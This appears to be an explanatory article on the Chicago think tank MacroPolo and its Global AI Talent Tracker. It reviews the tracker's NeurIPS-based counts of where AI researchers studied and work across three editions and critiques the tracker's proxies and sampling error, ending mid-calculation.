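# MacroPolo and the Global AI Talent Tracker

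## MacroPolo at the Paulson Institute, 2017 to 2025

MacroPolo was a think tank in Chicago that studied China's economy, technology and politics from 2017 to 2025. It was part of the Paulson Institute, a non-profit founded in 2011 by former US Treasury secretary Henry Paulson. Its best-known product in AI policy is the Global AI Talent Tracker, which estimates where leading AI researchers come from and where they work by looking up researchers with papers at one large machine-learning conference, NeurIPS. The tracker grew out of the staff's practice of compiling figures on China and turning them into graphics, though most of what MacroPolo published had nothing to do with AI researchers.

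The Paulson Institute was privately funded. *Supply Chain Jigsaw* (Ma, Song and Thomas, 2020) described it as a "think and do tank" that had no government support and aimed for a US-China relationship that helps maintain global order. That relationship was the institute's main subject for most of its history and still gets special weight, but the current programs are in green finance, conservation and multimedia.

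### The launch and the format

Evan Feigenbaum, then the institute's vice chairman, announced the think tank on June 29, 2017. In the launch letter (MacroPolo, 2017), he promised accessible research on China's political economy and on investment between China and the United States. He reasoned that China's attempt to find a more sustainable growth model would depend on politics as much as on economic policy, so researchers had to study the two together.

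Feigenbaum named seven people as the team: himself, Annie Cantara, Damien Ma, Joy Dantong Ma, Dinny McMahon, Matt Sheehan and Houze Song. Cantara worked on design and the website. Song, an economist, had worked at the Unirule Institute, a Chinese research organization, and then at Columbia University's Global Center for East Asia. Sheehan, who had lived in China from 2010 to 2016, led the research on Chinese technology, according to his Carnegie Endowment staff biography. McMahon writes on the Chinese economy and its debts. *China's Economic Transition* (McMahon and Polk, 2025) has chapters on local government finances and the stability of banks.

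Damien Ma ran MacroPolo. An early staff page lists him as co-founder and director, and a later one, *Damien Ma*, lists him as founder and managing director. He had been a senior analyst at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, where he advised institutional investors, multinational companies and the US, Japanese and Singaporean governments. MacroPolo was intended for a similar audience of market participants, corporate leaders and policymakers. In an interview for the Paulson Institute's *MacroPolo Turns Three*, Ma recalled choosing its subjects by elimination, because he did not think a small team could cover every China topic for every reader.

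The think tank stood out for its format. MacroPolo made interactive graphics and databases "instead of long research papers," as Ma and colleagues wrote in 2020. Two of these were ready at the launch. ReformPedia was a timeline and policy library for following the economic reforms that the Communist Party had promised in 2013. The FDI Gateway offered Chinese investors fact sheets on American states and offered Americans a database of Chinese firms that might invest. MacroPolo also had a blog, Two Fen, and later a podcast about China and Iowa. Cantara's group tested the products on users to see where they got stuck. MacroPolo's rationale, given on an early "About" page, was that information had become easy to get and noisy, so a think tank had to offer selection and insight.

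Outsiders used MacroPolo's work. The Heritage Foundation's *Politics & Law*, a list of resources on Chinese politics, includes a 2020 forecast by Damien Ma. The Economist's *As growth slows, the spectre of local-government debt looms once more* quotes Song's explanation that local officials might hesitate to borrow because they knew Beijing would probably press them to cut their debts again once growth had steadied.

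### Supply chains, party leaders and local debt

*Supply Chain Jigsaw*, from April 2020, is a good example of the method. Ma and colleagues wanted to know where the industries of the next decade would be based. They picked three products that go into other products: lithium-ion batteries, OLED displays (the thin organic screens in phones) and AI chips. They traced each supply chain from raw materials through components to the finished product and gave national market shares at each stage.

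The answers differed by product. China made 61 percent of the world's battery cells, while the United States made 9.5 percent, almost all of it at Tesla. China was far behind in chips. Taiwan's foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, held more than 80 percent of the world market, compared with 6.6 percent for SMIC in mainland China. One Dutch company, ASML, had a virtual monopoly on the photolithography machines that chipmaking requires, which cost about $120 million each.

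Ma and colleagues concluded that comparing countries' competitiveness means little without looking at the supply chain of a particular industry. They expected battery production to keep concentrating in East Asia unless other countries invested heavily or changed their policies. They advised Washington to be careful on chips because China was the largest buyer of semiconductors, and Western chip firms needed that revenue to pay for the research and equipment that kept them ahead.

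MacroPolo's interactive map *Making the AI Chip* shows where the raw materials for chips come from. The US production figure for boron, one of those materials, is confidential, so the map uses total US boron exports instead, and a data note explains the substitution. The talent tracker relies on a much bigger substitution, using the country of a researcher's undergraduate degree as a proxy for the researcher's origin.

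Chinese politics was harder to study with data because the Communist Party picks its leaders in secret. To address this, MacroPolo compiled *The Committee*, a directory of politicians' careers. Its last version covers the 205 full members and 171 alternates of the party's Central Committee. By 2020 the directory also had a network feature that showed where members' jobs and studies had overlapped.

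Neil Thomas, a MacroPolo researcher, used the feature in *Ties That Bind* (2020) to work out how far Xi Jinping had filled the Politburo, a 25-member body near the top of the party, with people he knew. Five members of the Politburo that took office in 2012 had direct ties to Xi, compared with fifteen in the 2017 Politburo. Career overlap is only a proxy for loyalty, but Thomas had some grounds for using it, since academic studies had found that overlap with the top leader strongly improves an official's chances of promotion to the Central Committee. The count is partly a matter of judgment because he also drew on press reports and the work of the scholar Cheng Li.

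The team then went further and made a forecast, which anyone can now score. In MacroPolo's *Selection 2022*, a web feature that went up ahead of the party congress of October 2022, it predicted the next Politburo Standing Committee, the seven people at the very top. It described two scenarios:

- With 70 percent probability, Xi would get a third term, Premier Li Keqiang and two others would leave, and Hu Chunhua, Cai Qi and Chen Min'er would take the three empty seats.
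- With 30 percent probability, Li Keqiang would stay, only two seats would open, and Cai and Chen would take them.

CSIS's *The Political Bureau of the 20th Chinese Communist Party Central Committee* (2025) lists the actual committee members as Xi, Li Qiang, Zhao Leji, Wang Huning, Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang and Li Xi. The main scenario was right about Xi, Li Keqiang's exit and Cai. It was wrong about Hu and Chen, and four seats opened instead of three. MacroPolo had hedged a little by naming Ding and Li Qiang as quite likely substitutes, and both got in.

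The team's bigger miss is further down the same page, where it dismissed an "outlier" scenario, in which Xi overwhelmingly dominated the committee, as not meriting serious consideration. The list for that scenario contains five of the seven eventual members. MacroPolo had left it no probability, since the two main scenarios already added up to 100 percent. Thomas's network analysis had done better on one point. He had written in 2020 that Chen and Ding had an advantage over Hu if personal networks kept mattering. Ding made the committee, but neither Hu nor Chen did.

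Song's main subject was debt. Chinese local governments borrow heavily through financing vehicles, companies that raise money for them outside the official budget. *Local Government Debt Dynamics in China* (2023) traces the practice, following the International Monetary Fund, to a lasting shortage of tax revenue, and finds that a reform in 2015 slowed it only moderately. Ma and Song, in *MP Econ Issue 19*, a newsletter from the second half of 2023, tried to settle whether the country's property slump was a passing dip or the start of a long crisis. They came down on the side of a crisis, and their argument went like this:

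1. Falling land sales deprive local governments of income, so they can no longer prop up their financing vehicles.
2. Beijing rescues the safest vehicles and the major banks, but the total is too large to save everyone, so it lets the remaining vehicles default.
3. The defaults bring down regional banks, which have nearly a third of their assets in loans to such vehicles.
4. Households and private firms absorb most of the cost, and growth stays weak for the rest of the decade.

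They forecast that at least 40 percent of an estimated $12 trillion in debt would go unpaid, a loss of about $5 trillion, or some 30 percent of China's GDP. At least 30 percent of regional banks would go bankrupt or merge into bigger ones. They expected the worst between mid-2024 and the end of 2025.

The evidence from 2025 suggests that the defaults did not happen on that schedule. Chen (2025), in *China's Local Gov't Debt Faces Test Over Next Five Years, Economist Says*, reported in July that local governments had doubled their debt in five years. The economist in the headline, Luo Zhiheng of Yuekai Securities, expected the real test of that debt to come during the five-year plan that began in 2026. In the meantime, the government gave borrowers more time, as the title of the Atlantic Council's *Beijing extends and pretends to deal with its mountain of local government debt* indicates.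 Ma and Song were right about the size of the debt problem, but they seem to have misjudged the state's response, which they had named as the main variable.

### The closure

By its last years, MacroPolo had widened its scope beyond China. A late "About" page organizes its work around "Four Ds" (deglobalization, decarbonization, debt and demographics) and applies them to all the G20 economies. The newsletter stopped before the rest of MacroPolo's work did. *MacroPolo Econ*, an entry in Reletter's directory, lists number 23 as the latest issue, published shortly before the US presidential election of November 2024.

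MacroPolo ceased operations "after eight years," the team wrote in a notice on its website, because the Paulson Institute would focus its independent research on supporting its own programs while it continued to diversify. The team gave no other reason. The site would stay online as an archive but would not be updated.

The notice has no date, but saved copies of the site suggest that it was posted in February or the first half of March 2025. It appears on a copy of the AI chip map from March 14, 2025, but not on a copy of MacroPolo's *Damien Ma* page from February 5. The earlier limit is uncertain because the notice was a pop-up window, which a saved copy can easily miss.

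Damien Ma became a senior adviser at Gavekal, a financial research firm whose staff page, *Damien Ma*, also dates MacroPolo from 2017 to 2025. On December 3, 2025, he became director of Carnegie China, the East Asian center of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a large American think tank. Carnegie's announcement, *Damien Ma Joins Carnegie China as Director* (2025), includes a welcome from Feigenbaum, by then Carnegie's vice president for studies. Sheehan had left for Carnegie well before MacroPolo closed and was a fellow there by 2022. He is now a senior fellow and co-director of its U.S.-China AI Initiative. Three of the seven people in the launch letter ended up at Carnegie, where the talent tracker also resumed in 2026.

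### NeurIPS, the conference behind the tracker

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, or NeurIPS, began in 1987 and takes place every December. Machine learning researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences instead of in journals, and NeurIPS is one of the largest and most selective. About 26,000 people registered for the 2025 meeting, according to NeurIPS (2025). The 2026 meeting runs from December 6 to 13 in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris.

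Peer review at NeurIPS takes between four and five months. Its *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set the submission deadline at May 6 and the decision date at September 24. Other researchers read and score each paper, and the authors can answer criticisms in writing. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and the answers. Senior area chairs and the program chairs then try to apply the same standard across thousands of decisions.

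NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the main track received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, or 24.5 percent. It acknowledges that growth has made reviewing noisier, partly because the chairs have to recruit less experienced reviewers. One set of reviewers may accept a borderline paper that another would reject.

Researchers present most accepted papers as posters, standing beside a printed summary and talking to whoever stops. They present a small number as talks, which the conference calls oral presentations. The official fact sheet for 2025 lists 87 of these, while Paper Copilot, a website that compiles conference statistics, lists 77 in the main track. Both figures are roughly 0.4 percent of submissions, so an oral presentation is much rarer than acceptance.

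There is no world register of AI researchers, so somebody interested in talent might count NeurIPS authors. The conference publishes a list of their names each year, and reviewers have already filtered it for quality. Every author also needs a profile on OpenReview, the site that handles submissions. NeurIPS (2026) requires people to enter all their affiliations, even part-time consulting and sabbaticals, so that nobody reviews a colleague's paper. An analyst can use this information as a starting point for finding out where each author works and where they studied.

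A count of this kind depends on the size of the conference, which has grown quickly. According to Paper Copilot, NeurIPS accepted 2,671 of 10,411 submissions in 2022, a rate of 25.7 percent. In 2025 it accepted about twice as many papers at almost the same rate.

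## The first Global AI Talent Tracker: authors at NeurIPS 2019

MacroPolo published the first edition of the tracker on June 9, 2020, after more than a year of smaller counts of NeurIPS authors. *The Talent*, an early MacroPolo web page, criticizes most existing estimates of AI talent for covering only a single moment and counting researchers without considering how good they were.

### The counts of 2019

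Joy Dantong Ma started with the 30 papers chosen for talks at NeurIPS 2018, out of 1,011 accepted. For MacroPolo's *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open*, published in April 2019, she looked up all 113 of their authors. Sixty-eight, or 60 percent, worked at American institutions, but only 29 percent of the 113 had taken their undergraduate degree in the United States. Ten had come from China. Nine were already in the United States, and the tenth was about to start graduate school there.

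Ma checked everybody, so her figures have no sampling error. But a handful of papers can change them, and reviewers disagree a lot about which papers are outstanding. NeurIPS measured this disagreement in 2021 by giving 882 submissions to two separate committees. One committee picked 25 papers as spotlights, which get extra attention at the conference, and the other rejected 13 of them. The first committee likewise rejected 13 of the second's 23 spotlights.

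In May 2019 Sheehan expanded his analysis from the talks to all 3,824 authors at the 2018 conference. For MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), he identified 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames, researched a random sample of 69, and scaled up the result to estimate that 955 authors, about a quarter of the total, were of Chinese origin. Of these, 59 percent were at US institutions and 33 percent at Chinese ones.

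Sheehan gave a margin of plus or minus 7.8 points at 95 percent confidence. That margin is right for the share of the 1,087 who really were of Chinese origin, about 88 percent, but too narrow for the 59 percent at US institutions, where the standard formula gives about 12 points. His estimate of how many people stayed in the United States after graduate school came from 14 researchers, 11 of whom were at US institutions. The stated margin for that estimate was 22 points, which gives a range from the high fifties to 100 percent. Sheehan warned that he had less confidence in this estimate.

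Ma then took a longer period. MacroPolo's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019), from July, covers the 15,616 authors whose papers NeurIPS had accepted over ten years, again by way of a sample. She made three estimates:

- 2,788 authors had undergraduate degrees from China, give or take 10 percent.
- 2,054 of them now worked outside China, give or take 19 percent.
- 1,712 of them worked in the United States, give or take 23 percent, which is a range of roughly 1,300 to 2,100 people.

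About three-quarters of the China-educated authors had left China. Their number at the conference had also grown, from around 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000. Some of that growth came from the expansion of the conference itself, which had quadrupled in five years, according to NeurIPS (2019).

### From 675 names to national shares

The first edition used a bigger sample than Sheehan's 69 and covered researchers from every country. The Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent* (2020) names Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee as the authors. They worked in four steps:

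1. They drew a sample of 675 people from the authors of the 1,428 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2019.
2. They found out where each person had taken an undergraduate degree, where they had gone to graduate school and where they now worked or studied.
3. They assigned a country to each of those institutions. The country of the undergraduate degree became the researcher's country of origin.
4. They computed shares. For example, 29 percent of the sample, or about 196 people, had Chinese undergraduate degrees.

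Assigning a researcher to a country is difficult because large companies have laboratories all over the world. For example, a researcher might take her first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing, earn a doctorate in the United States and then return to Beijing to work at Microsoft Research Asia. Her country of origin would be China, but her country of work would depend on the chart.

MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), the analysis published with the tracker, has one chart of the people at US institutions and another of where Chinese researchers are now. As noted under each chart, the first goes by the location of the institution's headquarters and the second by where the researcher is physically located. Because Microsoft has its headquarters in the United States, a Chinese researcher working for Microsoft in China is counted at a US institution in the first chart and in China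 in the second.

Both rules are reasonable. Counting by headquarters better shows which country's companies own the research, while counting by location better shows which country's visa policy affects the researcher. The choice also affects labs outside Beijing. DeepMind's main laboratory is in London and Google owns it, so the headquarters rule counts its London staff under the United States. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2019 Venue Overview* lists 152 author entries for DeepMind, about half as many as for Google itself. MacroPolo's staff noted in *Regional Dives*, a supplement to the second edition, that most of Europe's top-tier researchers outside universities worked for American companies.

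### Where the researchers came from and where they went

Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang, a research assistant at Carnegie, later restated the main shares from the first edition in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). The table shows the shares as they gave them.

| | Share of researchers by country of origin | Share by country of work |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20% | 59% |
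| China | 29% | 11% |
| Europe | 17% | 10% |

China produced more of these researchers than any other country, but the United States employed more than five times as many as China did. Of the researchers at US institutions, 31 percent had undergraduate degrees from the United States, 27 percent from China, and 11 percent each from India and Europe.

Of the researchers of Chinese origin, 56 percent were in the United States and 34 percent were in China. Among those who had finished graduate school in the United States, 88 percent had stayed and 10 percent had gone back to China. The 88 percent figure combines recent graduates with mid-career and veteran researchers, so it could hide a recent change. The group was also small, probably no more than about 125 people, so the sampling error is about 6 points. Only about one in ten researchers with a US undergraduate degree worked outside the United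 States.

Of the whole sample, 53 percent worked outside the country where they had taken their first degree. The comparison in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) implies 55 percent for 2019, so the staff may have revised some entries in between.

Paper Copilot's data, which list 2,992 author entries for the United States and 728 for China, provide a rough check on the workplace figures. People with several papers are probably counted more than once. The eight countries listed have 5,202 entries in total, so the American share can be at most 58 percent and the Chinese share at most 14 percent. These limits are close to the tracker's 59 and 11 percent, given the sample size and the different ways of counting.

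### The three visa hypotheticals

When the first edition came out, Washington was debating whether to restrict foreign students. One proposal would have suspended Optional Practical Training, a program that lets foreign graduates work in the United States for one to three years. Another would have banned visas for Chinese graduate students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. MacroPolo used the dataset to work out what three drastic policies would do:

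- If the United States rescinded the visas of all international students, it would lose more than 60 percent of its top-tier AI students and nearly 20 percent of its top-tier researchers overall.
- If it rescinded the visas of Chinese students only, it would lose 32 percent of its top-tier students, and the number of such students in China would more than triple.
- If it rescinded the visas and immigration status of everybody of Chinese origin who studied or worked there, it would lose 29 percent of its top-tier researchers. China's number would more than double, and the American lead over China would shrink by two-thirds.

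All three results assume that everyone affected returns to their country of origin. We can see how much this matters by redoing the third case with the rounded shares. Out of every 100 researchers in the sample, 59 are at American institutions and 11 at Chinese ones, an American lead of 48. About 16 of the 59 are of Chinese origin. If all 16 move to China, the count becomes 43 to 27 and the lead falls to 16. If they move to Canada or Britain instead, the count becomes 43 to 11 and the lead falls only to 32. So half of the predicted narrowing depends on the assumption that they return to China.

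MacroPolo presented the assumption as a device for the exercise, but the assumption does not fit well with its own conclusion, which expected both allies and competitors of the United States to gain some of the departing researchers. The results are best read as an upper limit on what China could gain immediately from people already in the United States. They leave out students who would otherwise have come in later years.

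Using undergraduate degrees to decide who is affected is also a problem, because a degree doesn't show immigration status. A Tsinghua graduate who moved to California in the 1990s may well be an American citizen with no visa to rescind, yet she moves to China in the third hypothetical. A Chinese citizen with a bachelor's degree from an American university, however, counts as American and does not move.

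In the Paulson Institute's press release, Sheehan said that the American advantage would disappear if the country began closing its doors to foreign researchers, including those from China. The United States would still be ahead in the third hypothetical, but his claim holds in the most extreme case. If every researcher in the sample who worked abroad returned home, the workplace column of the table would match the origin column, with China at 29 percent and the United States at 20.

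### What "top 20 percent" means

MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker* (2020) describes authors with accepted papers as about the top 20 percent of AI research talent. The figure seems to come from the 2019 NeurIPS acceptance rate of 21.6 percent. But that rate is the share of submitted papers that were accepted, so it does not show what percentile of researchers their authors belong to.

Far more than a fifth of the people who submitted papers had at least one accepted. The program chairs counted 15,920 submitting authors. Steve Hsu's *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021), a blog post about the tracker, puts the number with accepted papers at about 5,000, or nearly a third. This is partly because many people submit several papers and need only one to be accepted. NeurIPS found 85 authors with at least ten submissions each, and their average acceptance rate was 24.7 percent. If the decisions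 were independent, someone who submitted ten papers at that rate would have a 94 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

Acceptance rates also varied by type of author. Senior area chairs had about 35 percent of their submissions accepted, compared with only about one in ten papers on which no author had been invited to join the program committee. The gap could reflect skill and experience, but it could also reflect reputation, because more than half of the submissions were already online with their authors' names, and reviewers had seen some of them there.

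None of this covers researchers who never submitted to NeurIPS, such as those at companies that do not publish or in subfields with their own conferences. Any percentile ranking of the world's AI researchers would have to count them, and nobody knows how many there are. The tracker's sample could therefore be the top third of one group of researchers and the top few percent of another.

Sheehan had conceded part of this in 2019, writing in the notes to the six charts that NeurIPS was one conference and so necessarily an incomplete gauge of a country's talent. He listed citation counts, other conferences and machine learning contests as measures to add. The first edition still relied on NeurIPS alone. Its national shares cover only people who had a paper at NeurIPS in 2019, a narrower group than the label suggests, though this does not make the shares wrong.

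### Origin and sampling error

The undergraduate degree is a convenient sign of origin because researchers usually list it on their websites, while few list their citizenship. But it misclassifies anyone who went abroad for college. In the six charts, Sheehan had tried to reduce this problem by using the location of a researcher's high school where he could find it. He still called the proxies imperfect and thought they might slightly undercount Chinese researchers, because those who had gone to college in America would be counted as American. He also saw a possible bias in the other direction, since he had excluded some authors at Chinese institutions whose education he could not trace. Sheehan and Zhuang still call the undergraduate degree a "rough proxy" in their 2025 article.

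MacroPolo describes the 53 percent who worked outside their country of origin as immigrants or foreign nationals, but it defines origin as the country where someone earned their undergraduate degree. The group would therefore include an American who went to Oxford as an undergraduate and then came home, but not a Chinese student who went to MIT at 18 and never left.

Sampling error is easier to quantify. If Sheehan and Banerjee drew their 675 people independently, the 95 percent margin on the Chinese share of 29 percent is

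1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / 675) ≈ 0.034,

or about 3.4 points either way. For the 59 percent at US institutions it is 3.7 points. For shares within a subgroup it is larger: the 56 percent of Chinese-origin researchers who were in the United States has a margin of about 7 points, because there were only some 196 people of Chinese origin in the sample.

Accounts differ, however, on how MacroPolo drew its sample. According to *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, a newsletter item in The Batch about the first edition, MacroPolo picked authors at random. Hsu writes that it picked papers at random and took their authors. The Economist also drew whole papers when it applied MacroPolo's method to a later conference.

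This matters because co-authors tend to resemble each other. Four people on one paper often work in the same laboratory, and some may have gone to the same university, so they provide less information than four people chosen independently. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of authors per paper and ρ is the correlation between co-authors. With illustrative values of four authors per paper and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9 and the margin on the Chinese share grows from 3.4 to 4.7 points. Sampling papers also favors prolific authors. Sergey Levine, who had 12 papers at the 2019 conference, would have been about 12 times as likely to be selected as someone with one paper.

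The main results hold despite these limitations. The 9-point gap between China and the United States as countries of origin has a margin of error of about 5 points if the draws were independent and about 7 with the illustrative correction. The gap between 59 and 11 percent is far too big for sampling error to explain. Figures for smaller countries are less reliable, and in *Regional Dives* MacroPolo warned that some of its samples were quite small, with fewer than 35 people for the whole Middle East.

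### Six years later

The first edition covered 2019, and relations between the United States and China worsened in the following years. Chinese researchers faced visa delays, pandemic travel bans and a series of prosecutions, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Meanwhile, China's AI companies were becoming much better places to work. It would not have been surprising if many of the Chinese researchers in the sample had gone home.

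In December 2025 Sheehan and Zhuang published a follow-up based on the original 675 names. They looked up the current workplaces of the 100 people of Chinese origin who had been at US institutions in 2019. (The rounded percentages from the first edition imply between 107 and 110 people.) Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions elsewhere. On average, about 2 percent left each year.

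Many of the 87 had moved from universities into business. Forty-one worked for US companies, 40 were professors, and six were still finishing doctorates or postdoctoral positions. More than half of the 41 worked for one of seven large companies, including Google, Nvidia and Meta. Because Sheehan and Zhuang classified people by institution, the 87 could in principle include someone who had transferred to an American company's laboratory in Beijing.

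Of the ten who left for China, two founded companies, two took leading roles in AI at large technology firms, and five became professors at top universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, had gone from Tsinghua to a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. He started Moonshot AI in 2023, and its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download and build on. The departure rate weights everyone equally, so a low rate does not mean that the departures were unimportant.

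The follow-up is good evidence about retention because Sheehan and Zhuang tracked individuals over six difficult years. The 88 percent in the first edition is weaker evidence, since it only recorded where people were in 2019. But the follow-up group was fixed in 2019, when everyone in it had already reached the United States and had a paper at a leading conference, and many had careers and families there. The count excluded people who arrived later or chose not to come, so the result would still have been 87 out of 100 if Chinese students had stopped coming to the United States altogether in 2020.

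Sheehan and Zhuang acknowledged this limit. They read the figure of 87 as good news for the United States, but they also saw signs, in what they called limited data, that a larger share of talented Chinese researchers were staying in China from the start. Those signs came from the tracker's second edition, for which MacroPolo drew a new sample of NeurIPS 2022 authors.

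## The second edition and its continuation at Carnegie China

MacroPolo announced the second edition of the tracker on March 6, 2024. The staff called it the 2023 update, and its data come from NeurIPS 2022. The number of papers accepted at the conference had nearly doubled since the tracker's first edition, to 2,671, or 25.6 percent of submissions.

The biggest change was in the authors' countries of origin. China's share rose from 29 to 47 percent in three years, according to the Paulson Institute's press release, *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World’s Best and Brightest* (2024). The American share fell from 20 to about 18 percent, according to a New York Times story excerpted by OODA Loop, a news and analysis site.

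### Fewer researchers abroad

MacroPolo also found that researchers had become less mobile. In 2022, 42 percent worked outside their country of origin, down 13 percentage points from 2019. For example, nearly all Indian-origin researchers worked abroad in 2019, but by 2022 one-fifth worked in India.

Chinese researchers account for much, but not all, of the change. About two-thirds of them worked outside China in 2019, compared with 43 percent in 2022 if we use the 2022 retention rate from the later Carnegie edition. To match the overall figures, the share of other researchers working abroad must also have fallen, from about half to about 41 percent.

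The United States was still the most common place to work. People of American or Chinese origin made up 75 percent of the researchers at US institutions, up from 58 percent in 2019. Those of Chinese origin made up 38 percent, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, so those of American origin made up 37 percent. Both shares had grown since 2019, while the share from all other countries had fallen from 42 to 25 percent.

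MacroPolo looked separately at the most elite researchers, roughly the top 2 percent. The United States was "far and away the leading destination" for this group and had 60 percent of the top institutions. China's gains in 2022 were therefore clearest in the broad group of authors and weaker near the top.

Neither the press release nor the tracker's main page gives the sample size or the detailed coding rules. According to a note in MacroPolo's regional supplement, the institution rankings use a fractional count of authors, which normally means dividing credit for a paper among its authors. The missing sample size matters little for the main result. If MacroPolo again sampled about 675 people independently, the 18-point rise in the Chinese share has a margin of error of about 5 points. Even with 300 people, the margin would be under 7 points.

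It matters more for Japan and Singapore, which MacroPolo ranked worst in the Asia-Pacific region for keeping their own researchers.

### How Ma and Yang built the Carnegie edition

Damien Ma resumed the tracker after he moved to Carnegie China. He and Binyi Yang published version 3.0 through the Carnegie Endowment on September 23, 2026, under the title *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* It covers NeurIPS 2025, for which they counted 5,823 accepted papers and 25,677 authors. The conference's main track accepted 5,290 papers, so their count presumably includes papers from outside it.

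Ma and Yang kept the earlier method but used a much larger sample of more than 10,000 authors, 40 percent of the total. The exact number was 10,280, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Ma's article in The Washington Post.

AI tools made the larger sample practical. According to Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, the data came from the career histories that researchers enter on OpenReview. Ma and Yang used AI coding tools to help process them, and people checked the results. Stan does not say how many records they checked or how many mistakes they found.

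With 10,280 people, random sampling error is less than 1 percentage point either way. A bigger worry is that the people Ma and Yang could trace may differ from those they could not. Stan describes the sample as authors with full career histories, from first degree to current employer. A doctoral student who has just filled in a profile may be more likely to list a first degree than a professor who earned one thirty years ago. If students are more often in China than professors are, the sample will overstate China's share.

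China leads the United States as a workplace by 6.4 points in the sample. For such a bias to conceal a tie among all 25,677 authors, the United States would have to lead by about 4 points among those missing from the sample. A difference of more than 10 points between the two groups is possible but large. The Chinese share of first degrees may be less certain. 凤凰网 reports that The Economist's separate analysis of the 2025 conference put it at 51 percent, 6 points below the Carnegie figure.

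### More people work in China, but China has a net loss

Ma and Yang found that 41 percent of the researchers worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. China had not led on this measure in either earlier edition. Its lead was larger by country of origin, with 57 percent of the researchers coming from China and 13 percent from the United States.

China's retention rate rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025, above Europe's 60 percent but still below South Korea's 77 percent and the United States' 89 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang had suspected such a rise, but the second edition gave no retention rate for China that could confirm it.

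Yet Ma and Yang also report a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match the number of people in the sample who work in each country minus the number who earned their first degree there. They therefore include people who moved decades ago, not just those who moved in 2025.

The published percentages let us reconstruct the rest, with some rounding:

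- **China:** About 5,900 people in the sample took their first degree in China. Some 1,830 of them work elsewhere, and about 100 people with first degrees from other countries work in China. That leaves about 4,170 people working there.
- **United States:** About 1,370 people took their first degree in the United States. Some 150 of them work elsewhere, and about 2,300 people have come from other countries. That makes about 3,520 people working there.

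China can lose many more people than it attracts and still have a larger workforce than the United States, because it starts with more than four times as many graduates. About 98 percent of the researchers in China earned their first degree there, compared with about 35 percent of those in the United States.

For every 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States, there was one of American origin in China, compared with one for every 46 in 2022. China has been trying to attract more foreigners with a new visa for scientists and generous research grants, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). The Carnegie figures suggest that foreign recruitment has contributed very little to China's lead so far. Some of the roughly 100 arrivals may be Chinese citizens who went abroad for college and came home.

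Ma and Yang also report that the Chinese-origin share of researchers in the United States rose by 4 points between 2022 and 2025. If the 2022 share was the 38 percent that KrASIA gives, the 2025 share was about 42 percent. Combining these shares with the other Carnegie figures, we find that nearly two in five Chinese-origin researchers worked in the United States in 2022 and about one in four did in 2025. Their share of researchers in the United States could rise even as more of them stayed in China, because the whole group had become much larger and was growing faster than the other groups from which American institutions hire.

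Ma and Yang give two likely reasons more people stay in China. Graduates can more easily find jobs in the Chinese AI industry, and American visa restrictions make leaving harder, especially for graduate students in science and engineering. They cite a 2020 presidential proclamation that suspended entry for certain Chinese students and researchers.

Both reasons are plausible, but the tracker records where people are but not why, so it cannot separate the two. A third possible reason is a larger proportion of young authors, which could raise the retention rate without any change in where people eventually work. The first edition counted graduate students in the country where they studied. If Ma and Yang did the same, a 22-year-old at Tsinghua with a first NeurIPS paper counts as retained, even if she leaves for a doctorate in California the next year.

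### The other countries and the institutions

Peking University and Tsinghua University came first and second in the 2025 ranking of institutions, and South Korea's KAIST came third, up twelve places. Google had been first in 2022. Ma and Yang say KAIST ranks third for producing talent, while Stan describes the list as a ranking of workplaces. Stan's description fits better, since Google does not award undergraduate degrees.

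The National University of Singapore rose from 25th to 13th and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. This can be consistent with Singapore's poor retention in the second edition, because retention covers only people who took their first degree in Singapore, and a university can climb the ranking by hiring people from anywhere.

Europe became slightly more attractive as a place to work, but ETH Zurich and Oxford both dropped out of the ranking. In the second edition, retention had notably improved in Germany and France. India's share of researchers fell by 2 percentage points, and a smaller share of its researchers worked in the United States. No Indian institution made the ranking in either year.

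The editions are easy to misread because they use "elite" differently. In the second edition, "most elite" meant roughly the top 2 percent, a group in which the United States was far ahead. In the Carnegie edition, "elite" covers everyone with an accepted paper. A headline about China overtaking the United States in elite talent therefore concerns the broader group, not the top 2 percent. The American lead in that broader group had already been shrinking.

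### The three editions compared

The table gives two figures where the published accounts disagree.

| | First edition (NeurIPS 2019) | Second edition (NeurIPS 2022) | Carnegie edition (NeurIPS 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Researchers in the sample | 675 | Not given | 10,280 |
| Chinese origin | 29% | 47% or 46% | 57% |
| US origin | 20% | About 18% | 13% |
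| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% or 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% or 27% | 41% |
| Retention rate for China | 34% or 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Working outside country of origin | 53% or 55% | 42% | Not given |

China's share as a workplace can rise because more authors come from China or because more of them stay. We can separate the two with a calculation that is not Ma and Yang's own. The share of all researchers who both took a first degree in China and work there is the origin share times the retention rate:

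- 2022: 0.46 × 0.57 ≈ 26 percent
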